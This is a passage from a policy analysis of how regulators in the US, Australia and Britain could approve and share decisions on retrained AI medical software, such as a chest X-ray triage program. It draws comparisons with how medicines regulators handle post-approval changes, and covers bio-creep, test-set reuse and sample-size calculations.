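Small losses can accumulate if the maker compares each version only with its predecessor, as in the earlier example of version 9. If the margin is 0.02 of sensitivity per update, eight updates may lose almost 0.16 in total. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline limits the total loss to 0.02. IMDRF suggests that makers assess each planned change against the unchanged software, and says that plans should include continued monitoring of cumulative changes.

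The figure of 0.16 is a worst case. A version that has lost nearly 0.02 will usually fail a properly designed test, so eight such losses in a row are unlikely unless the maker is careless or keeps trying.

Repeated testing also raises the chance that at least one bad update will pass by chance. Suppose ten updates improve nothing, and each is tested for improvement at a 5% error rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten updates are rejected is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even if every test is done correctly. After twenty updates, or five years of quarterly releases, that chance rises to about 64%.

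### Approval policies and "bio-creep"

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what happens when a manufacturer repeatedly applies an approval rule with no regulator involved. They borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where standards can slip if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. They counted an update as acceptable if no performance measure fell by more than a set margin and at least one improved.

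Two simple policies compare each update with one earlier version, either the last approved or the first. A third policy requires an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far, and adds an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back only after a set period, so it cannot get an approval just by submitting many candidates. In a variant, the maker also gains budget by proving that a version is better than the previous best.

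The simulation ran each policy 50 times per scenario, with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first scenario, each update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one fell. In the second, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the maker retrained the model on a growing data set. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model.

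| Policy | Slow deterioration | Rise and fall | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 |

Comparing each update with the last version allowed sensitivity to fall by seven points when quality declined slowly, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Comparing updates with a fixed baseline prevented this but worked badly when quality rose and fell. The first model in that scenario was poor, so almost any update performed better, and the maker could replace a good version with a much worse one. Only the policies that compared updates with every approved version worked well in all three scenarios.

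The X-ray plan has the same weakness as the fixed-baseline policy. It sets floors only against version 1 and only records the comparison with the preceding version. If version 4 reached a sensitivity of 96%, version 5 could drop back to 93% and might still pass. A floor against each earlier release would protect the improvement.

The stricter policies also delayed good updates. In the growing-data scenario, average sensitivity at hospitals over the whole period was 0.825 under the error-budget policy, compared with 0.922 if the maker had released every update. These simulations used invented makers, some set up to submit bad models, so they show which rules can fail but provide little evidence of how often real products deteriorate.

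All the policies also relied on the patient population staying roughly constant. When Feng and colleagues changed over time which of two models was better, the error-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) presents policies meant to limit errors even as the data shift. The 2019 paper suggests a more practical safeguard, with human experts doing a thorough review every couple of years and the automatic policy running in between. A change plan does not prevent a regulator from asking for such a review.

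### Reusing the test set

Collecting and labelling 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung is expensive, so a maker will want to use them to test more than one release. The maker learns something about the images from each test. If version 6 fails and the maker adjusts it until it passes, the adjustments may work only on those images.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academic and FDA researchers, reports a simulation in which a developer tested 50 modifications to a model on the same 100 cases, using each result to choose the next modification. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With an uncorrected test at a 10% error rate, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of runs. On average, the AUC fell by 0.025 while the test results indicated a gain of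 at least 0.02.

One proposal is to tell the developer only whether a version passed, not its score. Even this leaks information, since each pass or fail can steer the next attempt. With 15 tests there are 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, possible combinations of history and next test, and a simple correction for all of them makes the standard so strict that few good updates pass. The proposal's better methods recycle the error allowance after each approval and use the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, the simple correction approved about two of 15 attempts on average, and the best new method approved 5.5. That method works best if the developer states its retraining procedure in advance, which a change plan already requires.

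The same problem arises when a maker tests many candidates at once. When Zhang and colleagues searched 100 slightly harmful candidates on one data set, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials without a correction and in 3% with the correction. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) found that, for ordinary prediction models, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates a developer would accept for a better validation score did no better on data held out from the start. The share was 20% on 12 clinical prediction tasks. Apparent gains of half a point or less were the least reliable, and 38% to 64% of them were false.

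Sunaryono's remedy is to choose an update on one part of the data, judge it on another and require a minimum gain. This cut the false share to 1.7% or less. Other rules that separated choosing from judging also did well, which suggests that the separation accounts for most of the improvement. The experiments used data in tables, so the same percentages may not hold for X-ray models.

The test for software that writes text may rely on another language model to grade the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for these grading models, and proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a grading model selected. Without that evaluation, a maker could tune its product to score well with the grading model.

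An independent laboratory that held the X-ray test set could tell the maker only "pass" or "fail" and give the regulator the full scores. It could also count the attempts, which a foreign official reading the final report would not otherwise know.

### When the test images change too

A maker that replaces its test images avoids tuning its model to them through repeated use, but then cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or easier images. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all at the FDA, propose three measurements to separate the two effects.

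*Learning* is the new model's score minus the old model's score, both on the new images. *Potential* is the old model's score on the old images minus its score on the new ones, which measures how much harder the new images are. *Retention* is the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. If the old model scored 0.6 on the old images, the new model scores 0.8 on the new ones, and learning is zero, the whole gain came from easier images.

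One study tested its measurements on chest X-rays from two public collections, varying the mix of collections and machine types to simulate a changing patient population. It trained each model on data from 1,050 patients, tested it on 300, and repeated the experiment 25 times. When the population shifted slowly, the models learned the new images and retained what they had learned before. When it shifted quickly, the highest score came at the step with the easiest images, and a later drop in the score coincided with better retention, so a regulator who saw only the score would have misread both steps.

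They also found that freezing all but the last layer of the network, which limits how much retraining can change it, preserved the model's performance on old cases but made it adapt poorly, and its score gradually fell. Makers can reduce this trade-off by mixing a sample of old cases into each new round of training, if privacy rules let them keep the old images. González and colleagues describe this method as successful in radiology.

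### Differences between hospitals and patient groups

An update that passes on American images may behave differently elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. A model trained on two of the systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 on images from the third. Their networks could also identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, so a model could partly predict pneumonia from where the patient was X-rayed instead of from the lungs.

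The gap can be wider for a product on sale. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested a sepsis warning system on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and at a threshold in the developer's recommended range it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Both studies are several years old, each stays within one country, and the models they tested were not being updated. The gap could well be larger between countries, where scanners and patients differ.

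Averages can hide the same kind of difference within one test set. Suppose retraining raises the X-ray program's sensitivity by 1 point on images from fixed machines, which make up 90% of the positive cases, and lowers it by 5 points on images from portable ones. The average rises by 0.4 points, so the release looks like an improvement, but a country whose hospitals rely on portable machines would get a worse program. The FDA asks makers to consider race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age when they plan changes, but a foreign population can differ in ways that makers have no reason to mention in an American plan.

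Measured examples of an update to a marketed device helping the average patient but harming a group are hard to find. Manufacturers keep the results of planned updates in their own files, and most published experiments, including those at the FDA, use simulated shifts, so how often this happens with real updates is unknown.

A relying country needs to establish that the program works well enough on its own patients, and then that each new version is still about as good on them as the version it accepted. A study like the sepsis study can establish the first, and a non-inferiority test can establish the second. The two methods need different amounts of data.

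### How many cases a local test needs

Suppose a regulator that wants evidence about its own patients, as Australia's does, compares version 5 at some hospitals with version 1 at others. The two versions see different patients, so the test has two independent groups. The number of positive cases needed in each group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(zα + zβ)² / δ²

where p is the expected sensitivity, δ is the margin, and zα and zβ are constants set by the error rate and the power. For a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a margin of 0.03, n is 0.18 × 6.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,240.

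Only patients who have the condition count towards the 1,240 per group. If one chest X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, the country would have to collect 124,000 X-rays per group and reliably identify the positive ones to test a single update. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. Testing patients over 75 separately would require another 1,240 cases per group from that age range alone. A large health system might manage this once, but hardly any country could do it every quarter.

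Comparing local performance with the American result also means comparing different patients. If the regulator treated the American figure as exact, it would need about 620 local positive cases, half as many as each group would need in a two-group comparison. It would need to make this comparison only when it first accepts the program, and perhaps again when its hospitals change their scanners.

For updates there is a cheaper design. The regulator, or a laboratory working for it, runs both versions on the *same* images. Most images are easy or hard for both, so the shared difficulty cancels out and only the disagreements matter. For two versions of equal quality, the number of positive cases becomes

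n = d(zα + zβ)² / δ²

where d is the share of positive cases on which exactly one version raises an alert. In the test of version 2, d was 0.058. With the same margin, error rate and power as before, the paired test needs about 400 positive cases in total, compared with 2,480 for the two separate groups. If the versions made their mistakes independently, d would be 0.18 and the saving would be only half.

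A paired test can also reduce the work of labelling. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) has experts label only the cases on which the two versions give different answers, because when the answers match, both versions are equally right or wrong. In replayed tests of 785 pairs of models, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled cases at random. The method also spreads one error budget over a series of updates, which guards against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues described.

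For the X-ray program, 40,000 ordinary images would contain about 400 collapsed lungs at the rate of one in 100. If the versions also disagreed on 2% of the healthy images, radiologists would examine about 800 images instead of 40,000. The regulator would still need to estimate how many collapsed lungs the full set contained, because the margin is a share of those cases. Hospital records might provide that estimate.

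Balachandran needed no labels in 56% of the tests of harmless updates, because the old and new versions disagreed too rarely for overall accuracy to have changed by more than the tolerance. A regulator should not use that shortcut for a rare condition. If one chest X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, two versions that disagree on only 0.5% of all X-rays could disagree on half of those that show one.

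The paired design also needs a working copy of version 1, which a relying regulator normally doesn't have. The maker would have to supply the old version along with the new one and let someone outside the company run both.

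## How medicines regulators share decisions on changes after approval

Drug companies also have to show, often to dozens of regulators, that a changed product is as good as the one first approved. *Unleashing the Power of Reliance for Post-Approval Changes* (Mangia, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a change in how Roche makes an antibody drug that affected 129 countries. Approvals from different countries can arrive years apart. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, found that in 63% of the countries it studied, a company had to allow at least 24 months for a 90% chance of approval for a manufacturing change. The maker of the X-ray program would release eight new versions in that time. Until the last approval comes, the drug company may have to supply the old version to some countries and the new one to others.

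### Three grades of change

Medicines regulators grade a change by how much it could harm the product's quality, safety or efficacy. The common scheme comes from Q12, a 2019 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules.

- For a high-risk change, such as making a biological medicine in a new factory, the company applies and waits for approval.
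- For a change of moderate or low risk, the company notifies the regulator within a set period before or after making it.
- For the least risky changes, the company only keeps a record, which inspectors may check.

The American 510(k) rules for devices lack the middle grade, so the FDA may not know that version 5 of the X-ray program exists.

Q12 also helps companies and regulators settle which changes need reporting. An *established condition* is legally binding information in the approval file that is necessary to assure quality, such as the purity limit of the finished drug. Any change to one requires a submission. The rest of the file, such as how the company developed its process, is supporting information.

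The company proposes a list of established conditions with its reasons, and the regulator approves it. A company that knows little about how its process affects the drug has to commit to many settings, while one that has studied the process closely can limit the list to the settings that matter most. If it also measures the product continuously during manufacture, it can commit mainly to results. Each company keeps its conditions, their grades and any changes approved in advance in one document, which it updates as it files changes.

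Countries have been slow to adopt these arrangements. Only three ICH countries had fully implemented Q12 by July 2025, according to *ICH Q12 and Post-Approval Changes* (2025), a Pharmaceutical Technology interview with a consultant.

### Approving a change in advance

A post-approval change management protocol is the medicines equivalent of a change plan for software. The company describes the change it intends to make, the tests it will run and the results the changed product must reach. If the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the tests and submits the results. The change then has a lower grade or a shorter review than it would otherwise need. For example, a new factory that would normally require prior approval might require only a notification. If the product misses any of the required results, the company has to use the ordinary route.

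In some ways these protocols are stricter than American change plans for software. The regulator receives the results of each change, whereas the maker of a 510(k) device keeps them in its own files. The company must also recheck its risk assessment before making the change, and it loses the lower grade if the risk has risen. But a protocol is easier to revise than a software plan. If a new test detects problems at least as well as the old one, the company normally only has to notify the regulator.

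ICH also excludes any change whose effect a company could judge only with new clinical or animal data, such as a new formulation that the body might absorb differently. A new factory can qualify.

### Comparing a biological medicine before and after

Living cells make biological medicines such as antibodies, and a small change in how the cells grow can alter the molecules. Companies therefore carry out a comparability exercise under the ICH guideline Q5E, which applies in Europe as EMA's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

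The company works out what the change could affect, sets criteria for similarity and tests the product made before and after the change. It may measure one property by several methods that work on different principles, so that one can detect a difference that another misses. The two products must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough about the drug to be confident that any remaining difference will not harm patients.

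If laboratory tests are enough to show that the changed medicine is comparable to the original, the company needs no new trial. If they reveal a difference that might do harm, the company should consider studies in animals or patients. It should also consider further testing if the laboratory methods are too crude to detect the differences that matter.

Several of these rules would suit software. Passing routine release tests is not enough to show comparability, because companies choose those tests to confirm ordinary quality, not to describe the product fully. A result within the limits but outside the usual trend may need investigation. Companies should also look for drift over a series of changes. Material from the main clinical trials can serve as a reference point, much as version 1 does for the X-ray program.

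If a change improves a medicine so much that patients benefit significantly, the new product may not be comparable with the old one, although regulators may still accept it. This rule would suit software badly, because makers retrain models to improve them and the best versions could fail a strict similarity test.

### New influenza strains every year

Influenza vaccines are the closest parallel to a model that its maker retrains on a schedule. The virus keeps mutating, so WHO recommends strains for the next season's vaccines twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Manufacturers change the strains but keep the production process, the dose and most of the tests. American and European regulators treat the update as a change to an existing licence and approve it on a fast timetable. They do not require a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents influenza, which would end after the season the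 vaccine was made for.

Laboratories can measure how much of the virus's main surface protein each dose of flu vaccine contains, but they cannot measure how well the vaccine will match the viruses that circulate months later. US estimates of effectiveness ranged from about 19% in the 2014–15 season to 60% in 2010–11. A vaccine can therefore meet its specification every year and still protect people about three times as well in one year as in another. Regulators accept this because last year's vaccine would probably do worse, and because researchers measure effectiveness each season.

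Long experience also suggests that a new strain seldom makes a vaccine less safe, but there are exceptions. In 2010, an Australian vaccine made by CSL caused fever convulsions in young children far more often than usual after a change of strains, although the production process was essentially the same. The vaccine had passed its release tests, and health authorities learned of the problem from reports about vaccinated children. They then stopped its use in children under five.

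### Several regulators assess one protocol

The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA, 2025) tested whether regulators could assess change protocols together. It received 14 proposals, accepted six and completed five between July 2022 and May 2024, after one company withdrew. The five, from AstraZeneca, Gilead, Merck KGaA, MSD and Roche, covered new factories, new testing sites and changes to manufacturing processes.

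The FDA, EMA or Japan's regulator led each case, and between two and five authorities took full part while others observed. The company sent every participating authority the same technical file. Each authority assessed it separately, then the teams met to agree on questions, which the lead authority sent to the company. Each regulator still issued its own decision under its own law.

ICMRA set a 120-day timetable, and the five cases took 105 to 122 days. In three of them, all the authorities decided on the same day. In the other two, the decisions came within two days of each other in one case and within 12 days in the other. Japan's regulator normally takes 12 months over such changes to biological medicines.

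The authorities agreed on 73 of the 83 technical questions they sent, or 88%. One case accounted for 46 of the 73, and without it the share is 82%. Half of the remaining questions concerned what a company must show when it moves a laboratory test to another site. ICMRA estimates companies received 25% fewer questions than they would have from separate assessments.

The regulators' assessors estimated that a joint assessment took about twice as long as an ordinary one. Some of the extra time went on learning a new procedure and dealing with poor document-sharing systems, so it may fall, but ICMRA still advises reserving joint assessment for high-impact changes. A joint review of each quarterly release of an X-ray program would be hard to justify, but a joint review of its change plan might be worth the effort because one decision could cover several years of updates.

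ICMRA extended the pilot in 2025 and opened it to generic medicines and other kinds of filing. It had accepted two of five new applications by September. One was a plan by Genentech, part of Roche, to make a drug substance at another site. The American, EU, British and Swiss authorities approved it at the same time in December 2025, according to McGhee's *Reimagining Global Drug Approvals*, a summary of a talk by a Genentech executive. Another EMA-led case concerned a recombinant replacement for a contamination test that uses horseshoe crab blood, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. The regulators in that case had to agree on a new way of measuring the product. AI regulators will face the same problem whenever a maker replaces its test images.

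### One regulator assesses and the others rely

The Genentech executive sees joint assessment as a step toward reliance, in which a company would submit a change to one authority and the others would accept that authority's assessment. In the pilots so far, companies still file in every country, but the national regulators work from one reference regulator's report.

In *Worldwide Regulatory Reliance* (2025), Ban, Graham and colleagues, all at Sanofi, report on a manufacturing change to a vaccine. Sanofi asked 21 national authorities to decide within six months, and 55% did so. Within ten months, 95% had approved the change, and the last approval came after 16 months.

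Roche asked 84 authorities to rely on EMA's approval of a change to one of its antibodies, and 48 agreed. The company aimed for approval everywhere in six and a half months instead of two and a half years. Mangia and colleagues, who work for Roche and Genentech, described the project before the authorities had decided on the change. Of the 48, 38 normally wanted extra documents or tests, but all 38 accepted the European file without country-specific documents. Five countries might have treated the change as a new registration but agreed to use EMA's classification.

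Eight of the 48 authorities did not normally accept a second change while still reviewing an earlier, overlapping one. Six waived the rule and two sped up the earlier review. Such a rule would almost immediately block an AI maker that releases updates every quarter.

It was easy to establish in this case that every country would get the same material, because Roche would supply them all from one factory using one process. If an AI model were fine-tuned for individual hospitals, they would not all get the same model.

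EMA now runs a wider programme with WHO. By the end of July 2026, companies had started 48 pilots involving more than 100 authorities, according to EMA's *Reliance for post-authorisation changes pilots*. The relying authorities receive the EU file, EMA's final assessment report and its approval letter. They approved 80% of the changes in the finished manufacturing pilots in less than half the usual time, and 75% of the authorities surveyed said they had saved resources. About half asked no further questions, as Palmi (2026) reports in *Using EMA assessments for Reliance in Post-Approval Changes*.

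These results come from companies that chose which changes to put forward and authorities that agreed to take part, and 36 of the 113 invited authorities did not. The early review covered only nine finished and eight ongoing pilots. Time savings varied widely by country. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* describes a pilot on a new use for a cancer drug, in which Oman took one week instead of eight months. Nigeria took seven months instead of its standard three, which the study counts as zero months saved. The pilots measured speed and workload, so they offer little evidence on whether the regulators made better or worse decisions.

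Outside the pilots, regulators rely on one another less for changes than for first approvals. Companies surveyed for *Reliance into Action* reported relying on EMA's assessment for first approvals in 26 of 70 countries and for manufacturing changes in 16.

In May 2026, regulators from 49 authorities met to discuss how to make it routine to rely on each other's assessments of post-approval changes. EMA's *Regulators-Only Workshop on Reliance for Post-Approval Changes (PACs)* (2026) recommends, among other measures, a standard declaration of sameness in which the company lists every difference between its files. It also warns against "full review, faster", in which assessors receive the foreign report but repeat the work.

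In *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post approval changes* (2025), the drug industry federation IFPMA recommends giving countries the flexibility to use one reference regulator for a medicine's first approval and another for later changes. This seems workable for a medicine with a full specification, but it could cause trouble for a retrained AI model, because the second regulator would judge the update against a baseline version it had never assessed.

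### What a retrained model has and lacks

Regulators can share decisions about medicines because they know how the company makes a changed product and can check it against a specification, a list of tests with limits that every batch must meet. Some of this is also true of a retrained model, which in one respect is easier to check than a medicine.

| What regulators use for a medicine | Does a retrained model have it? | What could stand in for it |
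|---|---|---|
| Tests of identity | Yes. A digital fingerprint of the file shows whether two copies match exactly | Nothing needed |
| A known process | Yes, if the maker keeps its code, data and settings | A list of established conditions for training and testing |
| Tests of each batch | Hardly needed, because copies do not vary | A check of each hospital's settings and scanners |
| A specification with limits | No. Accuracy depends on the patients and the scanners | A protected test set with a floor for each patient group |
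| Knowledge of how measurements relate to patients' health | Very little. The weights do not show which patients the model will fail | Tests on real cases, then monitoring in use |

A drug specification works across countries because a laboratory in Jordan that measures a drug's purity should get the same answer as one in Germany. The X-ray program has no comparable property. Its detection rate depends on the images as well as the model, so the rate measured in Boston may be wrong for Sydney.

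The testing of biological medicines suggests a partial remedy. Laboratories calibrate their tests against reference standards, which are samples of agreed strength that WHO and other bodies distribute. A shared bank of labelled X-rays could do the same for triage software if an independent laboratory held it and relying countries contributed images from their own hospitals. Each new version of the software would then get a score that all the regulators could compare.

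The ICH ban on protocols that need clinical data is a harder problem because, read strictly, it would rule out a protocol for retraining. Only cases from real patients show whether a new model works. Supporters of change plans can answer that a test on stored images is more like a laboratory test than a trial, because the maker can run it in hours and repeat it without exposing any patient to the new version. This answer holds as long as the stored images resemble those of the patients the program will be used on next.

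Influenza regulators cannot check that kind of resemblance in advance either, but they still approve the new strains. However, a public body recommends those strains, while the maker of an AI model usually chooses its own training data. Researchers also measure how well each season's vaccine works in the population, whereas the law often leaves it to the maker to find out how a retrained model performs in hospitals.

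## Relying on a change plan that another regulator approved

A medicines regulator that relies on a foreign decision about a manufacturing change can usually read the test results behind it. When a regulator approves a change plan for software, the results do not exist yet, and under American rules the maker may never send them to anyone. A country that relies on the plan therefore accepts updates that no regulator has examined, because another regulator judged the planned test adequate.

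If the maker of the X-ray program had filed its plan with version 1 and the FDA had cleared both, hospitals in Boston could receive version 2 as soon as it passed the test. Whether hospitals in Sydney and Leeds could receive it on the same day depends on rules that Australia and Great Britain have published only in draft.

### Australia's draft guidance

Many devices get their first approval outside Australia, including some that Australians developed, according to *Supporting MedTech Innovation in Australia* (2026), an article in the Medical Journal of Australia. The country's regulator therefore has a practical reason to decide how much to rely on a foreign change plan. TGA (2026) invited comments on draft guidance from 10 April to 5 June, and appears not to have finalised it by early December. The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash* describes the draft as a shift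 from approving each update to approving how a device may change.

The TGA offers makers two ways to use a plan. In one, the agency itself certifies the maker and assesses the plan while examining how the maker controls changes. It can issue the certificate but refuse the plan. If it accepts the plan, the maker must notify it of each substantial change made under the plan, and the agency records the notice without assessing the change.

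The other way relies on foreign evidence. A sponsor applies to enter a device in the Australian register on the basis of, say, an FDA clearance, and includes the plan that the FDA approved. If the TGA selects the application for audit, its staff use the plan in the audit. Otherwise they would normally not review it in detail. The sponsor is asked to:

- state in the cover letter that a plan exists and show that the overseas regulator approved it;
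- give the version number of the plan and explain how it applies to the software versions in the application;
- work out whether the planned changes would alter the register entry or the device's unique identifier;
- mark the differences when it later submits a revised plan, and justify the parts that stay the same.

These details would help an Australian official who cannot tell from the register whether the American clearance still covers the product on sale. With the plan on file, the official could at least ask the maker to show that version 5 falls within it.

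However, the draft does not mention notifying the TGA of each update when a foreign regulator approved the plan. The TGA would hear about version 5 if it had approved the plan itself, but not necessarily if the FDA had. Notice would make more sense for the FDA's plan than for the TGA's own, because the TGA knows less about a plan it has not read.

A plan also leaves Australia's filing rules in place. If a planned change affects the register entry, the sponsor still has to apply to vary the entry, although it can apply before the maker has built and tested the new version. Retraining the X-ray program would not affect the entry, so an American plan might not save the Australian sponsor any applications. But it would keep the evidence behind the entry current, because the FDA authorised in advance any version that follows the plan.

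### Why the plan must come from the same regulator

Under the draft, the TGA accepts a foreign change plan only if it was approved by the overseas regulator whose approval supports the Australian entry. A sponsor whose entry for the X-ray program relies on a European certificate could not attach a plan approved by the FDA. EU device law has no general provision for change plans yet, so that sponsor would have no plan to attach. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to choose the FDA as their reference regulator.

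The best argument for the rule is that a change plan depends on the baseline version it measures changes against. The maker in the example promises that no version's sensitivity will fall 2 points or more below version 1's. That promise means little to a regulator that accepted a different build, with different instructions or a different patient group. The rule also makes one authority responsible for both the product and its changes.

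The rule is stricter than necessary when two regulators have assessed exactly the same software, which a digital fingerprint of the model file could prove. If the maker also offered the software for the same purpose in both places, an American change plan would fit the European certificate as well as it fits the American clearance. The TGA could allow this exception without defeating the rule's purpose, but its staff would have to compare the two files, which is the kind of work that reliance is meant to save.

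### Australian patients and cumulative drift

The TGA wants each plan to explain why the data for retraining and testing remain relevant to Australia. The explanation should cover demographics, ethnicity, the range of disease, clinical and imaging practice, and the equipment that Australian hospitals use. The maker should also assess performance in subgroups that matter in Australia, and show that the data remain representative over time.

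This request is sensible, since the pneumonia and sepsis models described earlier did much worse in new hospitals. But it is hard to reconcile with relying on the FDA's approval. A maker writing a plan for the FDA has no reason to discuss Australian patients. Adding an Australian section later would revise the plan, and the FDA requires a new submission for almost any revision. If the maker instead sends the TGA a separate document, the FDA will not have approved it, and TGA staff would normally not study it unless they audit the application. Every maker could then be subject to the requirement without anyone checking whether they had met it.

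One remedy would be for the TGA to review the Australian part of every foreign plan, even when it leaves the rest to the FDA. That part is short, and the TGA is better placed than any foreign regulator to judge it. For the X-ray program, it could ask that the test set include images from Australian hospitals. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 400 Australian images showing a collapsed lung would be enough for a paired comparison of two versions with a 3-point margin.

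One of the TGA's examples suggests a way to get such data. The maker of software that detects eye disease plans to retrain it on evidence from its first two years of use in Australia, and describes in its plan which data it will collect and how it will inform users.

The draft separately addresses cumulative drift, the build-up of small losses in performance over many updates. The maker must explain how it monitors the combined effect of its changes, which signals would prompt an update, and how the evidence continues to support the intended purpose. If the TGA asks, the maker or sponsor may have to produce a history of performance at the baseline, at each step and in total, including any tests that a version failed. They may also have to show which software versions belong to which register entry.

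But the draft sets no limit on the total loss and does not define the baseline. If the FDA reset the American baseline when it cleared version 9, a sponsor could send Australia a history that starts at version 9 and shows no loss, even though the program's sensitivity has fallen by 1.5 points since the hospital in Sydney bought it. The TGA could prevent this by setting the baseline at the version that first supported the Australian entry and changing it only by its own decision.

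### Great Britain's planned route

The MHRA published a statement of policy intent on 21 May 2024, according to its *Implementation of the future regulation of medical devices*, and has since changed its plans for American devices. The statement proposed accepting devices based on foreign approvals but excluded some AI software, including software cleared through the 510(k) route. This would have excluded most American AI devices, because about 96% of the entries on the FDA's list came through 510(k).

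The government reversed the exclusion in July 2025, after a consultation. According to the law firm McDermott (2025), software cleared through 510(k) became eligible if its maker could demonstrate "entire equivalence" to the earlier device the FDA compared it with.

The MHRA (2026) published the resulting draft, the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, on 8 May. Under the draft, a device authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia could obtain a Certificate of International Reliance and go on sale without the British conformity mark, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*. A British approved body would issue the certificate after a lighter review than usual.

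MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) summarises that review for software in Class IIa or above. The approved body confirms the foreign authorisation, the device's risk class in Britain and the British requirements. It reviews the maker's plan for monitoring the device and any monitoring data from the past five years. If the device was cleared through 510(k), the body checks whether the argument for equivalence also satisfies British rules. It then looks for differences between the two countries that could make the software less safe or effective in Britain, and judges whether any change plan is appropriate.

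The equivalence check could be the hardest for an AI product to pass. The draft regulations require the two devices' technical and clinical characteristics to be the same, or so similar that they make no clinically significant difference, apart from intended improvements. Two triage programs from different companies can have the same purpose but quite different models. The FDA may find them substantially equivalent based on their test results, while a British assessor may want more explanation of why the two models would be expected to fail on the same patients.

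Britain would also accept domestic change plans for the first time. A maker would need an approved body to approve the plan and would have to include it in its technical file before making any of the changes, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. On the reliance route, the approved body's check of a foreign plan would presumably count as that approval.

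A British reviewer would always examine an American plan, whereas the Australian agency would normally read it closely only in an audit. The British approach takes more work, and Hogan Lovells says the capacity of approved bodies could be a bottleneck. But the reviewer would know what the plan permits before the first update arrives.

The draft would also exclude devices that entered Australia, Canada or the United States through a reliance route. The maker of the X-ray program could use its FDA clearance in Britain, but not an Australian registration that relied on the FDA's work. Using a British reliance certificate or change plan in Australia also looks difficult. Australia accepts British documents issued under the regulations as they stood on 1 December 2025, before either existed, so it would presumably have to update its own rules first.

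None of this is in force yet. In a March presentation, MHRA (2026) said it intended to lay the regulations before Parliament in the third quarter of the year. Hogan Lovells expected adoption in December 2026, entry into force in June 2027 and the start of the reliance route in mid-2028. As of early December, Parliament appears not to have approved them. For general devices, existing requirements would overlap with the new ones for three years, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Until the reliance route opens, a real maker could not take the X-ray program to Leeds on an FDA clearance alone and would need a British or European conformity mark.

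### The European route into Britain

A European mark may remain the easier way to enter the British market. On 21 October 2026 the British government announced that it would accept qualifying EU-marked medical devices indefinitely, without a British review before sale, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). The change still needs legislation. Law (2026), in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, notes that the change effectively shelves a plan to require a separate British mark for such devices by 2030.

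Britain could treat two similar plans very differently. If the EU adopts its proposal for change plans in device law, a notified body in Germany could approve the X-ray maker's plan, and later versions could presumably reach Leeds with no British check of the plan. If the FDA had approved the same plan, a British approved body would first have to judge it. This difference has more to do with trade and supply than with safety, since Britain depends heavily on EU-marked devices. A maker whose American plan met objections in Britain could try to get it approved in the EU instead.

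The British government also plans to expand reliance and recognition with trusted regulators, including the FDA. Its October release, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), also describes plans to set up an MHRA centre for AI and digital health and to make devices easier to trace. The government had just accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission, whose report came out in September as the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

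For change plans, the most useful form of this cooperation would be for the FDA to share its review notes. A British assessor who reads only the approved plan sees a 2-point limit on lost sensitivity, but not whether the FDA's reviewers had argued for 1 point or which patient groups worried them. Sharing may be difficult because many approved bodies are private companies and the notes contain a maker's trade secrets. The MHRA could receive the notes itself and pass the reviewers' concerns to the approved bodies without the trade secrets.

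### Only the changes that every country permits

Each country decides which changes need a submission, so a common format for plans does not give countries a common list of permitted changes. IMDRF acknowledges that countries with a reliance framework will have to consider these differences, which may affect what evidence they require, which standards they accept and whether results carry over to their own patients. It leaves the maker responsible for dealing with the differences. It also warns that plans must be compatible with self-certification, which some countries allow for certain products.

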